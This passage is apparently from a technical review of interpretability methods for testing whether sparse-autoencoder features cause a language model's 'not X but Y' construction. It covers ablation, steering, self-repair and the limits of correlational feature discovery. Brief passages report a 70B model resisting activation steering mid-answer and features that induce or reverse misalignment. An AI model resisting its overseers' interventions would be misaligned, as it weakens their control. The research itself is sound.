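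They then set the feature to fixed values only at the last token of the name. A value of 15.5, near the top of its natural range, changed the share by 1.5 points, with an interval that included zero. A value of 117.8, which the published steering had reached, raised the share by 12 points. The feature therefore had a clear effect only at strengths above 31.7, the highest value it reached without any edit.

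As a stricter test, Che and Li swapped natural values between matched prompts. Installation copies the feature's value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and removal does the reverse. A further test, rescue, makes an edit in an earlier layer that weakens the behaviour and then restores only the feature. Installation measures whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, while removal and rescue measure whether the model uses it. The results for installation and removal are shares of the natural difference between the prompts, and those for rescue are shares of the earlier edit's effect:

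| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 subject-verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unfamiliar-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Familiar-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

The agreement features from Marks and colleagues passed all three tests. The familiarity directions are differences between average activations on known and unknown names. Llama's direction could produce the behaviour almost completely, but removing it at that token made little difference. For the two single features, all the intervals included zero.

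The same tests would work for "not X but Y". Suppose the model begins a correction in 30 percent of samples from one prefix and 5 percent from a matched prefix, a difference of 25 points. If setting the feature to its first-prefix value in the matched prefix raises the rate from 5 to 8 percent, this reproduces 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 of the difference. If removing the feature from the first prefix lowers the rate from 30 to 12.5 percent, this removes 17.5 ÷ 25 = 0.70 of the difference. The feature alone would then start few corrections, but the model would need it for most of those it normally writes.

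A feature that can induce a behaviour may not be able to reverse it, and vice versa. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best induced misalignment in aligned Qwen and Gemma 2 models did not consistently reverse it in misaligned ones. OpenAI found features that could restore good behaviour but had little ability to disrupt it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1 but found it sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context, so a few striking examples are weak evidence of how a feature behaves in general.

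### When ablation has no effect

If ablating a feature doesn't reduce "not X but Y", the feature may be irrelevant, or the model may have other ways to produce the construction. An SAE can also split one property across several features, and a small test can miss a modest effect. In the example above, an observed fall of 2 points would have an interval of roughly −5 to 9, so the true reduction could still be substantial.

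The edit may also be too narrow. Che and Li used a direction that controls refusal as a comparison. Setting it to zero in one layer at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it in every layer at every token lowered them by 45 points.

Some redundancy already exists in the layer that the researcher edits. Cho, Wu and colleagues removed features that respond to a single word, then applied the logit lens to the same layer to see where that word ranked among possible next tokens. They counted the word as recovered if its rank number had at most roughly doubled. The word was recovered for 96 to 98 percent of features in two 8-billion-parameter models with Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71 percent in Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs. Both the models and the SAEs differ, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

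However, most of these ablations did affect the model's final output. In 178 of 208 single-layer tests, the word's logit fell significantly more than it did when random features were ablated. This included 31 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature can therefore look replaceable by rank and still contribute to the output. This suggests checking the log-probability of "not" at the onset token before concluding from an unchanged count that the feature does nothing.

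Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it comes from components that always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its size, and so counteract it less when it shrinks, rather than from a reaction to damage. For example, suppose a feature adds 4 to the logit of "not" and a later neuron subtracts a quarter of whatever the feature adds. Ablating the feature removes both the 4 and the neuron's subtraction of 1, so the logit falls by only 3.

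In four chat models, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to a change in the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common among other components. They also measured only one answer token, not free writing.

Backup components are hard to find by ablating one component at a time. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, eight of which are documented backups for a task that involves choosing the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating heads individually barely distinguished these eight from the others, with a rank score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers first removed the three main heads, then ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects had grown, the score was 0.94. A similar search for "not X but Y" would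 ablate the top candidate feature, then rank the other features again by how much their removal now matters.

Small edits may also fail because they fall below the threshold at which later layers respond. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer by increasing angles and found that later layers barely changed until the angle passed a threshold. If only the size of an edit mattered, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would reach the threshold at the same angle as either direction alone. They found that mixtures needed a somewhat larger angle when the two directions came from contrasting prompts or an SAE, but not when the directions were random.

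This pattern fits a theory in which models suppress interference between features while preserving the features themselves. The difference is modest. For directions from contrasting prompts, the typical fit implies a push about 5 percent larger for an even mixture, and the effect for SAE directions was even smaller. The pattern means that a weak edit with no effect is poor evidence against a feature for "not X but Y". It also makes random SAE features a fairer control than random directions, because the model may suppress random directions more.

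A large model can resist steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the question. The model explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of responses, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and in 3.8 percent of all responses the new attempt was better. Four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1 percent of responses. Setting 26 features associated with this behavior to zero lowered the share of restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while ablating random features did not lower it. With almost 4,900 responses per condition, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

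This kind of resistance could hide a steering effect that is strong in the first paragraph and gone by the third, so it helps to record where in each answer the construction appears. The restarts can also distort the count, because a model may write a "not X but Y" sentence such as "That's not a table, it's a list" to correct a mistake it actually made.

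## Why can a feature track a construction without causing it?

A feature can be active in every answer that contains "not X but Y" without helping to produce the construction. Some features make the construction more likely before it starts. Others respond to something that also leads to it, such as a request for advertising copy. Recording features become active because the model has already written the construction. All three kinds correlate with the construction, so a high discovery score doesn't show which kind a researcher has found.

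### Causes, shared causes and records

Suppose a user asks for a gym slogan and the model answers, "This isn't a workout, it's a way of life." A feature for advertising style is active while the model reads the request. If this feature raises the probability of "isn't" after "This", it is one cause of the construction.

The same request may activate a feature for superlatives such as "best" and "ultimate". If that feature affects only the choice of adjectives, removing it will leave the construction in place. The feature correlates with the construction because promotional requests lead to both. Another feature might respond to a completed correction by firing on the full stop that ends the slogan, which is too late to have caused the correction.

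*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with refusals. When an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request, something represented in an earlier layer may affect both the activation and the refusal. An intervention can test whether the activation itself affects the refusal. But a successful intervention shows only that the edit changes refusals under the tested conditions, and the model may have other ways to refuse.

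### A perfect correlation with no effect

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 prompts and writes the construction in 225 of its answers. The register feature is active on half of the prompts and raises the construction's rate from 5 to 40 percent. The superlatives feature is active on 90 percent of that half and 10 percent of the other half, but has no effect on the construction. The recording feature activates once the construction is complete.

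| | Register feature | Superlatives feature | Recording feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers where it is on | 500 | 500 | 225 |
| Construction rate when on | 40% | 36.5% | 100% |
| Construction rate when off | 5% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Correlation with the construction | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Overall rate before ablation | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Overall rate after ablation | 5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

For the register feature, the correlation is

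r = (0.20 − 0.50 × 0.225) ÷ √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.225 × 0.775) = 0.42

where 0.20 is the share of answers that have both the feature and the construction. A ranking by correlation would put the recording feature far ahead of the only feature that matters.

The superlatives feature scores almost as well as the register feature. A researcher who suspected the register feature could look only at the prompts where that feature is active. The construction appears in 40 percent of those answers whether or not the superlatives feature is active, so the correlation disappears. But this check works only if the researcher has found the shared cause and can measure it.

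Zero ablation of the recording feature can't change the first construction, because it alters activations only where the feature is active, and the feature is inactive until that construction is complete. Until then, the edited and unedited models compute exactly the same thing, so with the same random draws they write the same first construction. Mean ablation and steering can change it, since both also alter activations where the feature is off. Steering with the recording feature's direction might produce more corrections, although the feature had no such effect in normal writing.

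### When a record becomes a cause

The example measures whether an answer contains at least one complete construction. Within a single construction, a feature that records text the model has already written can affect what follows, because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one. For example, a feature that records "not a luxury" can help produce "it's a necessity".

In the library example, the model negates with probability 0.30 and then adds a replacement with probability 0.60, so it writes the construction 18 percent of the time. A feature might activate at "not" and stay active until the replacement begins. If ablating it cuts the probability of a replacement after a negation to 0.20, the construction rate falls to 6 percent, while the model still negates 30 percent of the time. Writing "not" activates the feature, and the feature makes "it's" more likely, so whether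 it counts as a record or a cause depends on which token the researcher wants to explain.

If an answer contains three corrections, a feature that turns on after the first and stays on reflects that correction but may cause the other two. Ablating it would not change the share of answers with at least one correction, but could change the number of corrections per 1,000 words, so a test should report both.

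### Tests that tell them apart

The simplest test is to check when the feature fires. The model predicts "not" from its activations at "is", so a feature that promotes "not" has to be active at "is" or earlier. Pages of top-activating texts highlight the token where a feature fires. If the highlight is on "not", the feature fired when that word was already in the text. If the feature's activation was zero on every earlier token, it can't have promoted that "not", though it may have promoted what followed. Earlier activity is weaker evidence that a feature causes the construction, because the superlatives feature would also be active before the construction starts.

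A second test ablates the feature only before or only after the onset token. No one knows in advance where the model will start a correction, so the program running the model has to watch for an onset token and switch the ablation on or off when one appears. Later layers store information about each earlier token, and attention draws on it, so ablating the feature before "not" can still affect the text after it, even after the ablation stops.

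To keep the two effects separate, a researcher can measure the choice to negate at the next token alone. For the choice to add a replacement, "not a luxury" goes into the prefix, and the edit starts at "not". These are the expected results:

| Feature | Active before the onset token | Ablated only before it | Ablated only from it onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the start of the construction | Yes | Fewer corrections begin | Little change to that correction |
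| Shares a cause with it | Yes | No change | No change |
| Records "not X" and promotes "but Y" | No | No change | Same number of negations, fewer replacements |
| Records the complete construction | No | No change | No change to that correction |

One feature can match two rows. For example, a register feature could make the model more likely both to negate and to add a replacement, so it would show an effect in both kinds of ablation.

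A third test runs the model on text it didn't write, such as a human essay. The model still computes features for every token, and a recording feature should fire on "not a luxury, it's a necessity" about as strongly in the essay as in the model's own answer. The most useful passages are those where the model gave the writer's "not" a very low probability, such as 0.001. If the feature fires there anyway, its activity can't come from the model preparing to write the construction.

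Conversely, a feature that promotes the construction should fire more strongly just before corrections the model expects than before those it doesn't. However, firing on human text doesn't rule out a causal role, because a register feature will also be active when the model reads a human advertisement.

In a similar test, Ma and colleagues inserted cue words into ordinary text, and many of their candidate "reasoning" features became active although the text contained no reasoning.

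### What recorded activations can't determine

A better statistic wouldn't remove the need for such tests. Suppose features A and B always have the same strength in ordinary text, and the logit of "not" rises by exactly that strength. The model might compute this increase in several ways:

| Contribution to the logit | Change when A is ablated from strength 2 | Change when B is ablated from strength 2 |
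|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −2 |
| 3A − 2B | −6 | +4 |

All three models produce the same activations and the same logits on ordinary text, so no analysis of those records can show which model is correct, or even whether removing B would make "not" more or less likely.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies only across the combinations of activations that occur in those prompts, while an edit usually moves the activation in some other direction. The recorded activations and outputs therefore don't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect, unless a researcher can rule out models that behave identically on those activations but respond differently to the edit. This limit applies to correlations, rank tests, differences of means and probes. Gradients supply the missing information because they are computed from the actual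 model and cover every direction around an activation.

In the experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed combinations. Each comparison used at most eleven prompts, though, and eleven activations can differ along at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The proof therefore shows that discovery scores can be wrong, but not how wrong they usually are.

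To measure that, Guo and colleagues compared attribution with predictions from a linear probe. The probe fits a straight line between a feature's strength and the output, then multiplies the slope by the size of the edit. Its error has exactly three parts:

probe prediction − attribution = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

The curvature term, called the Stein residual, appears when the model's response to the feature is not a straight line. Suppose a feature has strength 0 in half of the prompts and 4 in the rest, and the log-probability of "not" is 2 higher in the second group. The probe's slope is 0.5 per unit. But if nearly all of the increase happens around strength 2, the model's slope is close to zero at both 0 and 4, and a small edit to the feature's strength would do almost nothing.

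The omitted-variable term appears when other features change along with the one being measured. If features A and B change together but the logit depends only on B, a probe that reads only A will measure B's effect as A's. The term also covers features that act at tokens the probe doesn't read.

The covariance term matters when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. For example, a feature might have a strength of 4 and a slope of 0.5 in half of the prompts, and zero for both in the rest. Multiplying the averages gives an expected drop from ablation of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. But the estimated drop is 2 in half of the prompts and 0 in the rest, which averages to 1.0. The covariance term is zero for steering with a fixed coefficient because the edit is the same in every prompt.

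### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. None of the tasks concerned style. They first chose features with a statistical test of importance, and in the median case the attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's slope, depending on the model. When they instead chose the features with the steepest slopes, the slopes were typically about 130 to 400 times the measured steering effects.

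The slope and the attribution also sometimes had opposite signs. Noise can cause some disagreement, so the best evidence comes from cases where both were significantly different from zero. The signs differed in 27 of 141 such cases in the first set of features and 22 of 80 in the second.

For single-feature ablations, the gradient estimate matched the sign of the actual change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while the probe matched it in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing because it read only the last token and so often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a disagreement. A probe that averaged over token positions still differed in sign from the attribution in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

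A feature's rank on an importance test can be misleading about its effect on the output. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature changed this to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The 23rd-ranked feature had been making the correct answer less likely. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

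Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and they considered only cases where attribution had outperformed the importance test, so it illustrates the gap but adds no independent evidence. A feature associated with "not X but Y" could likewise suppress the construction, in which case ablating the feature would make the construction more common.

They also selected sets of up to ten features with each method and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by difference of means in 24. Their advantage over sets chosen by the importance test was less certain, with an interval that included zero. These comparisons ignore the direction of the effect, so a larger effect isn't necessarily more useful.

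Discovery scores can still supply candidates to test. Cho and colleagues correlate task success with activations on generated tokens only, because activations on the prompt mostly reflect how the model processes its input. They then steer with the selected features and discard those that don't improve the results. Restricting the search to generated tokens doesn't exclude features that only record the construction, since the model also processes a "not" that it has just generated. The steering test has to remove these features, but it may miss one whose direction can produce the construction when amplified.

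### Input features and output features

An input feature mainly responds to patterns in the text the model reads, while an output feature has a recognisable effect on the text the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these roles with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most according to the logit lens.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each where it is strongest:

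input score = share of those tokens that are among the 20 promoted tokens

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without a large increase in the feature's strength. In each run, they find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the increase − P without it

The score is close to 1 if the increase makes the model almost certain to write one of the promoted tokens.

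Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and the tokens it promotes are forms of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. When the steering was too strong, the model repeated "hair".

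If a feature that records "not" behaves like the "primary" feature, strong steering could make the model continue as if "not" were already there, so that "The library is" leads to "a luxury but a necessity". A detector that requires "not" would miss this effect on the second half of the construction.

Output scores were useful for choosing features to steer with. Without filtering, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens on average. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Filtering also helped within the later layers, so the score doesn't merely reflect a feature's depth.

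Arad and colleagues report that filtering improved results by a factor of two to three on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that grades whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. In two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, SAE scores rose from the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench originally reported to 0.546 and 0.470. But their own rerun without filtering scored 0.293 and 0.387, and filtering raised those scores by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2.

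The output score needs to be adapted for constructions because it covers only the next token after one short prompt, and the 20 promoted tokens may be unrelated to style. A better measure would be the change in the onset token's log-probability across many prefixes where a correction is possible. The input score could become the share of top-activating passages that contain a correction. A feature that scores high only on this adapted input score would probably be a recording feature.

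A feature can also produce something it doesn't track. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines toy models whose true features are known. In these models, an SAE feature's decoder direction can match a true feature exactly while its encoder fails to activate it when the true feature is present. Steering with that direction might produce the construction, but ablating the SAE feature would do nothing because it has no activity to remove.

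### Features that act through attention

A feature can affect later text without promoting any recognisable word. When an attention head processes a token, it compares a query from that position with a key from each earlier position, and brings in information mainly from the best matches. A feature can change the query, and therefore which earlier positions match best. It can also change the key, which affects how strongly later positions attend to this one.

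Liu and Deng used the weights alone to identify features that affect the next layer's queries or keys, multiplying each decoder direction by that layer's query and key matrices. They then set these features to zero on the texts that activated them most. For comparison, they used features that fired at the same position and had decoder directions of similar length. Features identified by their effect on queries changed the relevant attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as the comparison features, depending on the layer and model. For features identified by their effect on keys, the range was 9 to 37 times.

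A recording feature for "not" could work this way, by making the position of "not" easier to find when the model reaches the end of X several tokens later, and so helping to produce "but". Neither the logit lens nor the output score would detect this effect. This kind of effect could also explain why many middle-layer features score low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, since Liu and Deng found that features in those layers have the greatest potential to affect attention.

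In the early layers of Gemma 2, Liu and Deng found many features whose decoder directions promote coherent sets of tokens, while Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. The difference may arise partly because Gemma uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits. The logit lens can therefore list the input word that activated an early feature, even if the feature doesn't make the model more likely to output that word. In Llama 3.1, which has separate matrices, Liu and Deng found almost no early features that promote coherent sets of tokens.

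Liu and Deng remove a feature from a text that activates it strongly and measure how much a logit changes in either direction. Arad and colleagues instead add a feature to an unrelated prompt and require it to make a promoted token more likely. Removing a feature in the model's own writing is the more relevant test of whether it causes "not X but Y".

### One feature, different effects

Even a feature with a clear causal role may not affect the output in the same way each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how every logit changed, an approach they call feature-effect geometry analysis. If the removal always shifted the same tokens in the same proportions, all the changes would point in one direction, and a fixed steering vector should work across contexts.

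One study distinguishes value-like features, which hold stable information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. To find pointer-like features, it looked for those active in at least 90 percent of examples of copying, rule-following and similar tasks. Its SAEs covered one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

Ablating the pointer-like features hurt performance more than ablating random features in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In one task, the model had to find certain words in a list and give the label assigned to them. Ablating nine features lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating matched random sets lowered it to an average of 93.6 percent.

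The effects of individual features rarely had a simple shape, however. Of 239 pointer-like features, 159 fitted none of the categories, 74 had widely scattered effects, and only three had effects in a single consistent direction. Value-like features had more structured effects. Depending on the SAE, 14 to 36 percent had effects confined to a few directions, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects in a single direction.

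A feature that connects "not X" to "but Y" would probably be pointer-like, because Y depends on X. Removing it might lower the logit of "necessity" in one sentence and "journey" in another. A feature that promotes "not" could have a more consistent effect, at least on the onset token. Hoang and colleagues' criterion covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature could promote "not" every time and still fail because its effects on other words vary. A better test for a construction is whether ablating the feature moves the onset token's log-probability in the same direction across prefixes.

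Researchers can partly predict the effects of steering with a feature before they try it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses properties such as the feature's decoder direction, the features it fires with and the tokens it promotes. These helped to predict how stable the steering effect was across contexts and how much it changed other features. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' proof because some of the predictors come from the model's and SAE's weights, which ordinary activation records don't include, and because a prediction can be useful without determining the effect exactly.

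The effect can also change with steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers should test a feature at many strengths, alone and together with others, and compare it with random directions. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top-activating texts contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and steered with it while asking the model questions about itself:

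| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature at +500 often made the model write about being "deep in contemplation and introspection" instead of producing more disclaimers, as it should have if the feature simply promoted them. Most of the text at this strength was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 answers met the study's standard for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

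The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where steering with a similar feature at −200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 percent. The vocabulary stayed almost as varied. A search through 50 features in the Qwen model found no other coherent example, so such switches may be uncommon, or hard to find before the text breaks down.

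A feature for "not X but Y" could likewise produce more corrections at one strength and a different rhetorical habit at another. If researchers only counted corrections, the stronger setting would look like a success. They therefore need to read the steered text and record which constructions replace the one they are counting.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found features whose importance was visible only when they were steered together. Steering any one of three features at a coefficient of −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. In 7 of 72 answers, steering all three at −500 produced text with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of the content. Random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount did this in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three features produced no such text in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

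This experiment shows that testing features one at a time can miss a joint effect. If several candidates for "not X but Y" each seem to have no effect, a researcher should ablate them together before treating them all as recording features or shared-cause correlates. The experiment doesn't show that the model normally depends on the three features, because steering subtracts the same amount at every token, including those where the features are inactive.

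## What have studies of style features found?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have identified SAE features for the corrective construction and then ablated or steered them to test whether this changes how often a model writes it. Zamaraeva and colleagues, Boggia and others have studied the construction itself, but using texts, human ratings and reward models. The closest evidence comes from studies of features for other aspects of writing, such as storytelling and a translator's style, and of how models process the word "not".

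### Features that recognise machine-written text

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that distinguish text by language models from text by people. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE on every second layer, and added up each feature's strengths over all the tokens of a text. A classifier made of decision trees used these totals to predict whether a person or a model had written the text. With features from layer 16, it outperformed the best earlier detector for the same dataset.

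Some features could detect model-written text well on their own, with a simple threshold. The researchers described each of these features after reading the texts that activated it most. Feature 3608 responds to excessive complexity, 4645 to assertive claims, 6587 to wordy introductions and 8264 to repetition. Feature 8264 separated the output of GPT-3.5 and later GPT models from human text almost perfectly. But features 3608 and 4645 did worse than guessing on text by older models such as Flan, so these habits are not common to all language models. Student essays and online reviews were the hardest genres, because models imitate personal writing well in them.

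Gemma only read the texts, so this is evidence of tracking. A feature for assertive claims is still a plausible candidate for "not X but Y". Kuznetsov and colleagues did steer with their features, mainly to interpret them. They had GPT-4o describe what had changed in the steered texts. Its descriptions are very different from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which link feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to diabetes, so a search of those labels would have missed both features.

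A small study of advertising copy shows how little effect a reliable style feature can have. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell fine-tuned a 28-layer model on 1,200 synthetic passages in 12 styles, from legal boilerplate to whimsical copy for children. Blackwell then trained an SAE on that model, grouped features that fired together, and swapped each group's activity in or out to measure its effect on the output. One group of 11 features in layer 22 rose and fell almost in unison, but its largest effect on any passage was 0.008. A group of 134 features had a largest effect of 0.65 but an average effect of only 0.006, so its effects were either rarely large or inconsistent in direction.

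Blackwell found groups with almost no effect in both layers tested and in a model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius. However, the sparse autoencoder for the advertising model had 12,000 features and only 2,400 training examples, so many individual features may be unreliable.

### From telling to showing

In writing classes, "show, don't tell" means conveying emotion through bodies, objects and sensations, such as writing "his hands shook" instead of "he was afraid". *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports that a single feature can shift a model's prose in this direction. The feature is number 32213 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and number 15097 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Both are chat models, and each SAE has 131,072 features.

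The researchers wrote 60 scenes and had the models narrate each one in three ways: freely, without clichés, and under an instruction to show the emotion and never name it. They chose the feature that rose most from free narration to showing, excluding any that were also prominent in the narration without clichés. This exclusion helps rule out features that respond to any request for better prose.

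One test scene was a couple breaking up over dinner. When the researchers steered Gemma with its feature, the scene opened with the clink of silverware, the hiss of a steamer basket and the murmur of other tables, without naming any emotion. The change in Llama was less clear. Its steered scene had streetlamps and a corner table, but also "a melancholy veil" and heavy hearts, which state the mood directly. The recommended steering coefficient for Llama was 4.5, and at 7.5 the output turned into academic prose.

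The evidence for these two features consists of quoted passages like these, so it is hard to say how often the steering works. All of it comes from steering, so it doesn't show whether the models normally rely on these features.

The study tested its emotion features more systematically. Five language models classified each steered text as expressing one of 12 emotions, and at least three had to choose the same one. A feature passed if at least four of seven texts expressed the intended emotion and no other emotion was assigned to two or more. One Llama feature promotes "comedy" and "comedian" according to the logit lens, but two of the three texts it produced expressed embarrassment.

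Steering with a random feature made the text incoherent, and the panel of judges mistakenly classified six of seven such texts as expressing "confusion". A judge that has to choose among rhetorical devices might make the same mistake, so a test of "not X but Y" should let it answer that the text is incoherent or contains none of the devices.

The researchers looked for two more literary techniques in Llama, using 12 pairs of passages for each. They found a feature for defamiliarisation, which describes a familiar thing as if it were strange, and it passed in 7 of 10 texts. They found none for free indirect discourse, which gives a character's thoughts without phrases such as "she thought". Steering with the candidate features produced defamiliarisation instead. The researchers suggest that free indirect discourse is a structure defined partly by missing words. The corrective construction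 is also a structure, but its most common forms contain fixed words, which should make a feature for it easier to find.

### Effects on single word choices

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of individual writing features. The researchers used about 6,000 public-domain books to train a 14-billion-parameter model to turn a prompt into a plan and then into a novel. They also trained an SAE on the model's activations. The SAE has 82,944 features, 64 of which are active on each token.

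Their search for features had five steps:

1. A language model read 3,600 generated samples and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which the team merged into 1,632.
2. A language model marked the words that expressed each label. The team ranked features by how closely they followed these marks and by an attribution score.
3. A language model renamed each candidate according to the passages that activated it.
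4. The team tested whether editing the feature changed the model's preference between two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace".
5. They checked the text around each tested word and discarded features that responded mostly to formatting.

The fourth step is close to the test needed to find the corrective construction, because it measures a choice at one token. The support score in this table is how much ablating a feature lowers the logit lead of the word that fits the feature's description.

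| Feature or family | Tests | Mean support | Tests with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Search for a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Uncanny secrets | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory prose | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

On average, ablating the conflict feature multiplies the odds of the fitting word over its alternative by e^−0.847 = 0.43. For the explanatory-prose family of features, the factor is 0.98. This family is the largest that Zierstek and colleagues kept, and it fires throughout passages that explain how a plot or a fictional world develops. Its activity tracks this style of writing well, but ablating it hardly changes the odds of the tested words.

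However, the word pairs may be the wrong test for that family. A feature for explanatory paragraphs could affect clause order or sentence length without making "truth" more likely relative to "routine". The pairs suit features with a topic, which may be why the conflict feature did best.

An average can also hide opposite effects. The feature for uncanny secrets raised "secret" relative to "ordinary" by 0.46 but lowered "conspiracy" relative to "romance" by 0.74. A feature for corrections might likewise promote "not just" and suppress "not only", and its average score across the two would be close to zero.

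These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team calculated them only for features that had already passed a causal test.

### Styles spread over many features

Editing hundreds or thousands of features together has had larger effects on whole texts. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how story-like a text is, scoring it from 1 to 5 for agency (characters who act and feel), event sequencing, and world building. They used three base models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B), with a public SAE on every layer.

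One study selected features for story-like writing by correlation alone. A language model rated how story-like 13,530 short texts from 18 genres were, and the researchers kept every feature whose average strength had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings. This gave 695 features in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama. The researchers then zeroed each model's set of features on 394 other texts, which people had rated, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Predictions worsened more on texts rated as more story-like, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86. For random feature sets of the same size, the correlations were close to zero.

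The team then had Gemma and Llama write stories and explanations on the same topics, and two other language models rated the results. Ablation changed the average ratings as follows:

| Model and ablated set | Agency | Events | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, narrative features | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma, random features | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama, narrative features | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
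| Llama, random features | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

This is good evidence that the sets help cause story-like writing. After the researchers ablated only the agency features, for example, Llama responded to a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with general repair advice. Ablating all the narrative features also lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story, by 9.1 percentage points more than random ablation in Gemma and 6.4 points more in Llama. It lowered accuracy on science questions no more than random ablation did.

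The random sets had the same number of features as the narrative sets, but they were not matched for activity. This could explain part of the gap in ratings, though it would not easily explain why there was no extra damage on science questions.

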